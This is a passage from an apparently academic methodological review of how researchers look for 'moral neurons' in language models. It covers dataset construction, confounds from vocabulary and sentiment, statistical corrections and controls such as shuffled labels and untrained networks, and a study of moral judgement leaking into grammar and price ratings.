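Reblitz-Richardson built a larger set of pairs in a more controlled way and used it to study the OLMo models. Starting from hand-written examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, generated 1,200 candidate pairs, 200 for each of six foundations. Automatic filters removed duplicates and any pair in which one sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They also compared the sentences' embeddings (vectors that summarise meaning) and scanned for keywords. A language model checked whether the sentences sounded natural and whether the neutral ones were really neutral. A program then drew 40 pairs per foundation, 240 in total, using a fixed random seed. Most experiments used 192 of these pairs to train probes and 48 to test them.

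In this dataset, "moral" means morally relevant, not morally good. "She betrayed the woman" is the moral sentence of its pair, and "She greeted the woman" is the neutral one. The pairs therefore test for moral relevance, and a neuron can pass without distinguishing right from wrong. The example pair also differs in valence, because greeting someone is friendly.

Reblitz-Richardson's descriptions of the pairs are not quite consistent. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, the sentences in a pair have the same structure and differ by one word. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the neutral sentence matches the moral one in length, syntax and topic, which allows larger differences. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls them minimal pairs but doesn't specify how many words change.

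The filters fit the looser description better. If every pair differed by exactly one word, both sentences would have the same number of words, and a limit on their length ratio would exclude no pairs. A ratio of 1.5 allows a six-word sentence to be paired with a nine-word one.

An earlier version of *DeepSteer*, the software package behind these studies, probably matched its sentences much more loosely. According to Reblitz-Richardson's documentation (2026), version 0.1.0 starts from 300 moral sentences and by default pairs each one with a sentence of similar length about a subject such as cooking, weather, sports or gardening. A neuron that responds to sentences about how people treat one another could distinguish the two sentences in such a pair without responding to morality. This version probably predates the 240 pairs, which come from a file labelled v2, but it shows how much "moral/neutral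 pairs" can vary within a single project.

The v2 file is public, and Reblitz-Richardson gives a checksum for confirming the version. Anyone reusing the pairs should check how many words differ in each, because pairs that differ by a single word support stronger conclusions than loosely matched ones. Counting how many moral sentences describe good acts and how many describe bad ones is just as important. If nearly all are like "She betrayed the woman", the dataset compares wrongdoing with ordinary behaviour, and neurons like B in the soup example will not show up.

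### How far words alone can go

Even when paired statements differ by only one word, that word is a confound. To measure its effect, Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier using only which words each sentence contains, without their order or the language model's activations. It reached 86% accuracy on the 240 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Words like "betrayed" probably recur often enough to identify most sentences as moral or immoral. A neuron that responds to a small set of loaded words could therefore distinguish moral from immoral statements very well on this dataset.

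A direct check is to leave out every pair that contains some form of "betray", select neurons using the rest and then see whether they respond correctly to the omitted pairs. Paraphrasing the statements is another. Reblitz-Richardson describes both checks for probes but ran neither, and instead wrote a second dataset of 200 pairs that keep the verb fixed. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. These pairs compare moral with immoral statements, so they test polarity. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

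| What changes | Moral version | Immoral version |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | lying to protect a brother | lying to humiliate him |
| Person affected | giving the last loaf to a hungry stranger | giving it to a wealthy stranger |
| Consequence | keeping a secret to keep a sister safe | keeping it to keep her hurt |
| Role or context | a judge accepting a gift to free an innocent prisoner | a judge accepting it to free a guilty one |

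The rules for this dataset are stricter. Each sentence has 8 to 20 words, the two sentences in a pair differ in length by at most two words, and neither contains any of 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder" or "stole". The two sentences must also share at least 60% of their content words, compared with about 20% in COAI's stranger pair. Meeting these rules took about five rounds of rewriting, because a high overlap leaves few words that can change an act's moral status.

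The word-only classifier reached 63% on these pairs, so vocabulary is a much weaker clue here, though still a clue. Reblitz-Richardson calls the changed words individually mild, but "humiliate" seems stronger than that. The dataset's four kinds of pair also allow a useful test that the 240 pairs do not. Researchers can select neurons with three kinds and test them on the fourth, where the changed words are almost entirely different.

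However, the tighter wording makes some of the moral labels doubtful. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger may be pointless, but it is hardly immoral. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner is taking a bribe, even if the prisoner is innocent. The phrase "to keep his sister hurt" is so odd that a neuron could respond to the wording rather than the moral content. Raters who had not seen the intended labels could catch many of these problems.

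### What makes a neutral statement neutral

Neutral statements need to be chosen as carefully as moral ones. An earlier version of Reblitz-Richardson's dataset gave unstable results for liberty, and the problem went away after neutral sentences that accidentally had moral content were removed. A sentence such as "The guard locked the gate" could easily have moral content in a set about liberty and oppression.

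Using one set of neutral statements for every foundation can also make the foundations look more alike than they are. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated this with probes for six non-moral properties. When each property had its own matched neutral sentences, the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.013, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When all six shared the same 40 neutral sentences, it rose to 0.53, because each direction then partly reflected whatever distinguished those 40 sentences from the others.

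If the 40 neutral sentences are all about household objects, a single neuron that responds to people will be more active on statements about care, fairness, loyalty and every other moral foundation, so it will look like a general moral neuron. Matching each moral statement with its own neutral version largely avoids this.

### When a language model writes the statements

Generating pairs with a language model takes little effort, so it is practical to discard most of the candidates. But if a language model also checks the results, as it did for the 240 pairs, the dataset will tend to contain cases that language models easily recognise as moral or neutral. Subtle wrongs and acts whose status depends on unstated facts are likely to be left out, although they would best distinguish a neuron that responds to morality from one that responds to loaded words. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo,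 Nozza and colleagues, 2026) points out that little is known about how closely language models' moral judgements match people's.

Reblitz-Richardson compared generated statement pairs with scenarios that people had rated. The 30 scenarios, five per foundation, came from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a collection in which survey respondents had sorted each scenario into a moral foundation. In OLMo-2 7B, the direction derived from these scenarios for each foundation was only weakly similar to the one derived from the generated pairs, with cosine similarities from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. With so few scenarios the estimates are noisy, which lowers the similarity. The agreement is still evidence that the generated pairs capture something not specific to those pairs, but a neuron selected with one set might well not respond selectively to the other.

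Statements written by people also reflect particular moral views. In COAI's pair about homeless people, for example, the immoral statement is that society has no obligation to intervene. Someone who gives generously to a shelter might agree with that statement because they think such help should be voluntary. A neuron that responds differently to the two statements could therefore be responding to political outlook. COAI acknowledges that its dataset may not reflect the full cultural range of moral judgement.

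Both of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets are entirely in English, which is another limit. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied probes across languages and found that moral representations in models' middle layers are shared across languages, but they describe the moral subspace as "shared yet different". Neurons found with English statements may therefore only partly carry over to other languages, which could be tested simply by translating the statements.

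Statements that people disagree about can also be useful. Suppose that raters from two countries agree about theft but disagree about whether an adult child may refuse to support a parent. If a neuron's activation consistently matches one group's ratings of the disputed statements, researchers learn whose moral judgements it tracks. They could not learn this from statements about theft, because both groups rate those the same way.

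## Scoring neurons and counting what chance would produce

Running one pair of 13-token statements through Llama 3.1 8B produces about 12 million neuron activations. To turn these into a list of candidate neurons, a researcher has to decide which quantity to record, how to combine its values across a statement's tokens, and how to score the difference between moral and immoral statements. Each decision affects which neurons make the list. The model has so many neurons that a lenient selection rule will select thousands that have no preference for either kind of statement.

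### What to record in a gated layer

A researcher could record three quantities from a gated neuron. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making feed-forward layers more efficient, calls them the up-branch activation (u · x), the gated nonlinear activation (σ(g · x)) and the intermediate state, which is their product. Only the product determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

Recording the wrong quantity can reverse a result. Suppose a moral statement gives σ(g · x) = 1.76 and u · x = −1.5, while an immoral one gives 0.31 and 1. The gate, σ(g · x), is more open for the moral statement. But the product of the two values is −2.64 for the moral statement and 0.31 for the immoral one, so the neuron seems selective for the immoral one when scored by the product.

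The sign of the product is also arbitrary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), a study of 12 models including Llama 3.1 8B, points out that reversing the signs of both u and the output vector leaves a neuron's effect on the stream unchanged. Training normally starts from random weights that favor neither sign, so a model is equally likely to end up with either version. A search of a gated model should therefore find about as many "immoral neurons" as "moral" ones. COAI reports only a handful of immoral neurons, which would be odd if its models were gated and it recorded the full product.

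Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this problem by scoring positive and negative activations separately. But this doubles the number of tests in Llama 3.1 8B to 917,504, which affects the chance calculation below.

### From many tokens to one number

Most scores need one number per statement, usually the neuron's activation at the last token, or its average or maximum across all tokens. A hypothetical neuron might have activations of 0.1, 3.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 on the five tokens of "He stole the soup." It clearly responds to "stole", but its last-token activation is 0.1, its average is 0.7 and its maximum is 3.0.

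The residual stream at the last token can draw on the whole statement, so this position suits neurons that respond to what the full sentence describes. But at a full stop the model is also predicting how the next sentence might begin, and a neuron that responds to a verb may no longer be active.

The average picks up such neurons, but a spike raises it less in longer statements. With the same spike in a 16-token statement and 0.1 on the other 15 tokens, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.28.

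The maximum has the opposite problem. If a neuron has a 5% chance of spiking on each token, whatever the statement is about, it will spike at least once in 49% of 13-token statements and 56% of 16-token ones. In COAI's stranger pair, the moral statement is roughly 13 tokens long and the immoral one roughly 16, so the difference in length alone could make this neuron look like an "immoral neuron".

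None of the three is right for every neuron. Choosing one before seeing the results matters most, because someone who tries all three and keeps every neuron that passes under any of them could get up to three times as many neurons that pass by chance.

### Five scores

Let mᵢ be a neuron's activation on the moral statement of pair i, and wᵢ its activation on the immoral one. The common scores are:

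- Mean difference: the average of mᵢ − wᵢ.
- Consistency: the share of pairs in which mᵢ is greater than wᵢ.
- Cohen's d: the mean difference divided by s, the typical spread of the activations within each set. If the two sets have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2).
- Area under the ROC curve (AUC): the chance that a randomly chosen moral statement gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen immoral one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.
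- Firing gap: the δ that Su and colleagues used, here the share of moral statements on which the neuron is active minus the share of immoral ones.

Three made-up neurons, each tested on five pairs, show how far these can disagree.

| Neuron | Moral statements | Immoral statements | Mean difference | Consistency | Cohen's d | AUC | Firing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but steady | 0.012, 0.021, 0.033, 0.042, 0.052 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040, 0.050 | 0.002 | 100% | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0 |
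| One spike | 5.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.88 | 20% | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Strong | 2.0, 1.1, 3.0, 0.6, 1.3 | 0.5, −0.1, 1.0, −0.1, 0.2 | 1.3 | 100% | 1.8 | 0.96 | 40 points |

A single statement gives the second neuron a large mean difference and a fairly high Cohen's d, even though the neuron activates more strongly on the immoral statement in the other four pairs. Consistency and AUC reveal this reliance on one statement.

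The first neuron's activation differs in the right direction in every pair, but it varies much more between topics than between the two sides of a pair. Cohen's d and AUC compare the two sets as wholes, so this neuron scores low on both. For matched pairs, it often makes more sense to divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This paired d is 2.8 for the weak neuron and 2.7 for the strong one, so the unpaired score is also worth reporting to show which response is large.

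The firing gap discards the most information. It can also be misleading in a gated layer. A nearly closed gate gives a slightly negative value, so if u · x is also negative, their product is positive and the neuron counts as firing.

A small effect can have a very small p-value. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a network of 598 artificial units that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to a control condition, with p below 0.001. But the standardised difference (d′, which is similar to Cohen's d) is only 0.15. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, this gives an AUC of about 0.54, so such a unit would be almost useless for telling the two kinds of text apart.

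### Why 0.005 is not the same cutoff for every neuron

COAI's second filter, a minimum difference of typically 0.005, favors neurons with large, erratic differences over neurons with small, consistent ones. If a neuron has no real preference and its differences over 40 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average will exceed 0.005 by chance about 47% of the time, so the filter hardly affects it. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the average exceeds 0.005 about 6% of the time, and with 0.004, it practically never does. But a neuron that responds 0.004 more strongly to the moral statement in every pair also fails the filter.

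A more basic problem is that an absolute cutoff depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying a neuron's u by ten and dividing its output vector by ten leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes every activation of that neuron ten times larger. A difference of 0.001, which fails the filter, becomes 0.01, which passes. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector removes this dependence, because the result measures how far the neuron moves the stream. Consistency, Cohen's d and AUC are not affected by the rescaling.

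### How many neurons pass by luck

Suppose that every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is indifferent, so that in each pair the moral statement is as likely to get the lower activation as the higher one. Each pair is then a coin toss, and the chance that a neuron prefers the moral statement in at least k of n independent pairs is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. Multiplying P by 458,752 gives the expected number of false "moral neurons".

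| Pairs | Rule | Pairs needed | Chance per neuron | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 2.8% | 13,000 |
| 100 | 55% | 55 | 18.4% | 84,000 |
| 240 | 60% | 144 | 0.12% | 540 |
| 240 | 55% | 132 | 6.9% | 31,500 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 | 13.4% | 61,500 |
| 40 | 55% | 22 | 31.8% | 146,000 |

These numbers are for the moral direction alone, and the same number again would pass as "immoral neurons".

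Schacht and Lanquillon looked for neurons in each of six domains separately, so the 40-pair rows are probably the relevant ones. With 40 pairs and the 60% threshold, a neuron that doesn't distinguish moral from immoral statements has a 27% chance of passing in one direction or the other for any given domain, and about an 85% chance of passing for at least one of the six. Passing the consistency filter is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is related to morality.

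A magnitude cutoff removes some of the neurons that pass by chance, but how many depends on the scale of their activations. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models* describes the neurons that passed as a relatively small subset. Either the 0.005 cutoff removed nearly all the chance passes, or the selection was stricter in practice than the typical thresholds. The paper's account mentions no comparison with shuffled labels, held-out data or an untrained network that would show how many chance passes remained.

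The calculation assumes that neurons respond independently of one another and that the pairs are independent too. Neurons often respond alike, which doesn't change the expected number of false passes but makes the actual number vary much more. Pairs are also rarely independent. If ten of them reuse the same sentence frame, they may be equivalent to only two or three independent pairs, and chance passes become more common than the table shows.

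A strict remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of wrongly labeling even one neuron as moral at 5% or less, each neuron needs a p-value below 0.05 / 458,752, or about 0.00000011. A neuron that responds more strongly to the moral statement in all n pairs has a p-value of 1/2ⁿ, so no neuron can pass with fewer than 24 pairs. Also testing for neurons that respond more strongly to the immoral statement raises the minimum to 25 pairs.

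With more pairs, a neuron can pass without a perfect score. The threshold is 36 of 40 pairs, or 161 of 240, which is only 67%. Using more pairs therefore lets a study detect weaker effects. If a neuron has a 75% chance of responding more strongly to the moral statement in each pair, it has a 1.6% chance of reaching 36 of 40, but a more than 99% chance of reaching 161 of 240.

### A procedure for ruling out chance

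The most direct check is to shuffle the labels. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap "moral" and "immoral". Apply the same swaps to every neuron, so that neurons that respond alike continue to do so, then rerun the whole selection and count how many pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in this field, gives the p-value after B such repeats as

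p = (1 + number of repeats that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

Twenty shuffles of the labels can give a p-value as low as 0.048, and they need no new runs of the model because the recorded activations stay the same. If 70,000 neurons pass with the real labels and an average of 61,500 pass with shuffled labels, the surplus may be real, but a researcher cannot tell from the counts which neurons belong to it. To test individual neurons, a researcher can record the highest score that any neuron gets in each shuffle. A neuron passes if its score with the real labels is higher than at least 95% of those maxima. This test accounts for the number of neurons and the correlations between them.

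If a few errors in the list are acceptable, controlling the false-discovery rate misses fewer selective neurons than Bonferroni does. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks all N neurons by p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × q / N, and keeps the first k. On average, at most a share q of the kept neurons should be false positives, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Suppose that 2,000 neurons prefer the moral statement in at least 31 of 40 pairs. With q at 10%, the procedure would keep all of them, including about 156 that reached 31 by luck. It would also keep neurons that Bonferroni would exclude for scoring below 36 of 40.

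Shuffling and statistical corrections only guard against chance results. If the immoral statements contain more negations, a neuron that responds to negation will pass both tests because its activation really does differ between the two sets. The next step is to test the candidate neurons on new statements, preferably by other authors and in other sentence forms, so that the new set doesn't share the old one's flaws. Before this test, the researcher has to fix the list of candidates and whether each should respond more to moral or immoral statements.

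Some candidates will pass again by chance. Of 61,500 neurons that passed the first test by chance, about 8,250 would also reach 60% on 40 new pairs, so thousands of neurons could replicate even if none of them responds to morality. The researcher should compare the replication rate with the 13.4% expected by chance, or apply a correction again to the candidates. The researcher should also report the scores from the new statements, because the original ones are inflated. Neurons that don't distinguish moral from immoral statements but reach 60% on 40 pairs by chance average about 63% on those pairs and 50% on the next set.

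The researcher then repeats the search in a network with the same architecture but with all or some of its weights randomised. Randomising all of them shows what the architecture and the statements produce without any learning. Randomising only the layers and keeping the trained token vectors is a stricter test, because those vectors already contain much of what the model has learned about individual words. The random weights should have the same typical size as the trained ones. Otherwise, activations will generally be larger or smaller, and a cutoff such as 0.005 will give different counts for that reason alone.

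Finally, researchers should run the same search, with the same number of pairs, on a contrast unrelated to morality, such as past versus present tense or kitchens versus gardens. This search will probably find many neurons, since models track tense and topic. If it finds as many as the moral search, the number of moral neurons is not evidence of anything special about morality. If the two lists also share many more neurons than chance predicts, the shared neurons may respond to any change in wording.

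### Findings that such baselines weakened

The closest precedent comes from image recognition. Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects developed "number neurons", which respond to how many dots an image contains. They counted a unit as a number neuron if it responded significantly to the number of dots but not to changes in their size, spacing or shape. Using 336 images, they found that 3,601 of the 37,632 units in the network's last convolutional layer (9.6%) passed this test. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on an untrained network, and 12.8% of the units passed. In the trained network, the share fell to about 2% when they used 20 images per condition instead of seven, and to zero at 80. They concluded that the number neurons were an artefact of using too few images.

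Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, though. At the test's significance threshold of 0.01, noise alone should have produced fewer than 400 such units, but there were 3,601. Adding images also makes it easier to detect small effects of dot size or shape. Either effect disqualifies a unit, so the share could fall even if many units do respond to number.

Other researchers interpret the untrained result differently. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of a trained image network, found number-selective units and considered them real. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports such units before training, but their responses varied more and their preferred numbers clustered toward the ends of the range.

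Both sides agree that units can pass the test without training. Likewise, if as many neurons passed a test for moral selectivity in an untrained model as in a trained one, the count would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. Some of the responses could still be more than noise, so the size and steadiness of the responses are also worth comparing.

Similar comparisons have weakened some of the evidence for sparse-autoencoder features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, a language model could describe the resulting features about as accurately as those from trained models. However, features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models became less tied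 to particular tokens in later layers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features match known concepts.

A baseline can also support a finding. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for similar features in different models. In the same comparison between randomised models, similarity was very low and only 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, so the similarity between trained models seems to come from training.

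An unrelated contrast can be as useful a control as an untrained network. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) searched for units involved in understanding other people's beliefs. Their units were coordinates of each layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here. They compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the models on questions about beliefs. They did the same with units selected by comparing hard with easy arithmetic. On all three sets of questions about beliefs, removing the arithmetic units hurt performance more than removing the belief units. With only ten stories on each side, the search may have picked many units by chance, and the researchers recommend larger and more varied sets.

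The example most relevant to morality is a test for sentiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some locations in the scan appeared to respond because the researchers deliberately tested thousands of them without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this effect with BERT, an older language model, using random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of BERT's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, although this correction would probably remove them.

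A second experiment used 1,000 sentences and trained probes to detect sentiment in each layer. The probes on the trained BERT clearly beat chance in every layer, and this result would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. But they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Averaging over tokens preserves a lot of information about which words a sentence contains, even when the layers are random, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The same could easily happen with moral statements, since a classifier given only the words reached 86% on Reblitz-Richardson's 240 pairs. A moral neuron that beats chance on those pairs may therefore do no better than a neuron in an untrained network.

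## Separating morality from sentiment

A neuron can pass every check for chance and still respond only to how pleasant a statement is (its valence), because morality and valence usually go together in moral datasets. The most extreme example is *Value Entanglement*, a study of how moral content affects language models' other judgements. Its original sentences describe acts that range from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. When the language model Claude Opus 4.8 rated them for morality and for valence, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 1.00, on a scale where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Analysing those sentences alone therefore could not show which of the two properties a neuron responds to.

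People might have rated the valence differently from Claude. In one of the morally good sentences, the narrator forgives a drunk driver who killed their brother, and in another, testifies against corruption despite threats to their family. For the correlation to reach 1.00, Claude must have rated these sentences about as pleasant as their morality would predict, which suggests that its valence ratings partly measured approval. A correlation based on human ratings would probably be lower, but still high.

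Sentiment and valence also differ. "The charming swindler delighted the widow with flowers and emptied her bank account" has positive wording but describes something bad. Many papers on language models call both properties sentiment, so a study that controls for one has not necessarily controlled for the other.

### A two-by-two test

Separating morality from valence takes four kinds of text. The activations below are averages for a hypothetical neuron over many texts of each kind.

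| Kind of text | Example | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| moral, pleasant | She taught her delighted grandson to swim. | 0.80 |
| moral, unpleasant | She held the dying soldier's hand all night. | 0.30 |
| immoral, pleasant | They watched the sunset from a yacht bought with stolen pensions. | 0.70 |
| immoral, unpleasant | He beat the prisoner until she fainted. | 0.20 |

The usual comparison is between pleasant moral texts and unpleasant immoral ones, which gives a gap of 0.60. Moral and immoral texts of the same valence differ by only 0.10 (0.80 − 0.70 for pleasant texts and 0.30 − 0.20 for unpleasant ones), while pleasant and unpleasant texts of the same moral status differ by 0.50. Valence therefore accounts for five-sixths of the gap, so calling this a moral neuron would be misleading.

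Adding a few exceptions to a dataset doesn't help much. Suppose that half the texts are moral, half are pleasant, and the correlation between the two properties is r. The gap between moral and immoral texts is then

gap = 0.10 + 0.50 × r

If nine in ten moral texts are pleasant and nine in ten immoral texts are unpleasant, the correlation r between morality and pleasantness is 0.8 and the gap is still 0.50. A regression on both properties can recover the 0.10, but it needs about 1 / (1 − r²) times as many texts to be as precise as a balanced design. That is nearly three times as many when r is 0.8 and 50 times as many when r is 0.99.

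The four averages can reveal patterns that the two overall effects hide. For example, a neuron that averages 0.80 on pleasant moral texts and 0.20 on the other three kinds has an overall moral effect of 0.30. But the difference is 0.60 among pleasant texts and zero among unpleasant ones, so this neuron responds to a particular combination, perhaps heart-warming stories. A selective neuron should distinguish moral from immoral texts among both pleasant and unpleasant ones.

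In a comparison of moral and neutral text, a neuron that responds to emotional intensity could look like one that responds to moral content, whether good or bad, because rescues and assaults are both more intense than heating soup. Ruling this out requires texts that are intense but morally neutral, such as descriptions of a violent storm or a long-awaited reunion. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson describes such a control, a matched set of non-moral pairs that differ in emotional charge, but did not run it.

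### The sentiment neuron and later work

Valence is a serious rival explanation partly because researchers found a sentiment neuron long before anyone looked for moral ones. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing this unit's value. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, so the unit is not a neuron in the sense used here. Sentiment also varies much more among product reviews than in most text, which may be why the network developed a unit for it.

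Researchers who later studied transformers mostly looked for directions instead. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a range of models, a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. On a standard set of film-review sentences, removing that direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, for example, a model that started at 90% would fall to about 60%.

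Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. The model apparently collects a passage's sentiment at punctuation marks and names, which have no sentiment of their own. This matters for studies that record a neuron only at the last token, because the full stop at the end of a moral statement may carry a summary of its sentiment. A neuron could respond to that summary without responding to any emotional word, so checking which words activate it could miss its connection to sentiment.

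More recent evidence suggests that a single direction does not fully capture sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time and either telling its customers clearly or leaving them to wait. Each version came in eight styles, including formal, casual and child-friendly. The researchers then subtracted the activations for the negative text from those for the positive text.

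Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction in every style, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. But in individual pairs, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length. Some of the remainder was related to tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added the tone-related part to Llama's activations, judges who didn't know which answers were steered preferred the steered ones for the target tone 92.8% of the time, and the answers kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

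A researcher might try to control for sentiment by removing the sentiment direction from a layer's activations and checking whether the activations still differ between moral and immoral statements. Results from Du and colleagues suggest that this control is weak, because most of the difference between positive and negative texts would remain. Any remaining difference between moral and immoral statements could therefore still reflect sentiment. Using moral and immoral statements that are balanced for sentiment is safer.

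### Moral, grammatical and economic value

*Value Entanglement* tests whether language models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic value. The researchers began with 17 sentences, seven about good acts, seven about bad acts and three about neutral ones. In one set, they wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" ends up as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." In the other, they kept the acts but added background objects at four price levels. In the kidney example, the nurse wears anything from a $25 Casio watch to a Patek Philippe. Each set has 68 sentences.

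People distinguished between morality and grammar. An average of 41 people rated each sentence in the grammar set on each property, and the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. In the price set, the correlation between moral ratings and retail prices was also 0.05.

Many open-weight models did much worse. Eleven of them gave significantly higher grammar ratings, on a scale from −10 to 10, to sentences about good acts. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which people rated 8.22. The effect on price ratings was often larger. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of what the objects were worth correlated at 0.73 with morality and only about 0.3 with actual prices.

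Morality affected the models' grammar and price ratings, but grammatical errors and expensive watches had little effect on their moral ratings. Those moral ratings closely matched people's, usually with a correlation of about 0.98. In the strongest closed models, morality did not affect grammar or price ratings. For example, the correlation between moral and price ratings was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Asking the affected models to reason step by step before answering removed the effect on grammar ratings in all 11 models and the effect on price ratings in 15 of 19. The confusion may therefore mostly affect quick answers, and models can often avoid it by reasoning first.

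In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammar ratings remained correlated after controlling for the probability the model assigned to each sentence. This control matters because wrongdoing and bad grammar might both be rare in training data, which could explain the correlation.

These results suggest a third explanation for a candidate moral neuron, that it may respond to goodness in general, including good grammar and expensive objects. A simple check would be to record the neuron's activations on the two sets of 68 sentences, which are public.

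### The moral direction and its reversal

To see whether the confusion appears inside the models, the researchers used residual stream activations at the last token to compute a direction for each kind of value. For morality, they averaged the activations over 48 sentences about very good acts and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about very bad ones. They measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction.

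In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. As in the ratings, errors and moral content both affected a sentence's position along the grammatical direction, but only moral content affected its position along the moral direction. The correlation between morality and price varied more across layers. It was positive in some early layers but −0.80 in layer 17, so someone searching for neurons that respond to both could reach opposite conclusions in different layers.

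Before they were trained to follow instructions, the models showed similar overlaps between directions, so learning to predict text seems to be enough to produce some of the overlap.

The researchers next changed the activations while the models gave their ratings. At every token, they replaced the activation vector x with

x′ = x − α (d · x) d

where d is the moral direction, scaled to length one. If a token's vector has a component of 3 along d, setting α to 1 reduces the component to zero, which is ablation in the ordinary sense. The researchers found that this did not have reliable effects on moral ratings, so they set α to 2. They call this "double ablation", but it turns the 3 into −3, so it reverses the moral component instead of removing it.

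In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also moved the grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of animal size and other unrelated properties did not change, so general disruption can't explain the results. An earlier version of *Value Entanglement*, which covered only morality and grammar, describes the confusion as "repaired" in its abstract.

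Reversing the component along this direction may help because only about half of morality's influence on grammar ratings passes through it. Removing the component would then halve the influence, while reversing it would make the two halves cancel out. If all of the influence passed through this direction, reversal should instead make the model favour the grammar of sentences about bad acts, which would be just as wrong. This explanation would fit the researchers' suggestion that morality may be represented redundantly, and would mean that the model still has the moral information after the intervention.

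None of this shows that the direction tracks morality rather than valence. The good acts used to build it include smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and the bad ones include setting off a nuclear bomb to cause a tsunami. The two groups surely differ in valence as well as morality. They also differ in topic, because several bad acts involve technologies such as engineered viruses and missile systems. The researchers checked that the direction did not track animal size, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, but reported no similar check for valence.

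### How much of the effect is valence

The researchers did test valence in the models' ratings. They wrote 17 morally neutral scenarios ranging from pleasant ("I sink into a hot bath at the end of a cold day") to unpleasant (finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard). As before, they made one set with grammatical errors and one with background objects. If valence explained the original results, these sentences should produce similar correlations.

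Valence ratings correlated only weakly with grammar ratings. The average correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.37 between moral and grammar ratings on the original sentences, and the correlation with valence was significant in only one of the 11 affected models. Valence had a significant effect on price ratings in eight of the 19 affected models, and in three of those eight its effect was larger than that of morality. The table shows five of the models.

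| Model | Valence and grammar | Morality and grammar | Valence and price | Morality and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
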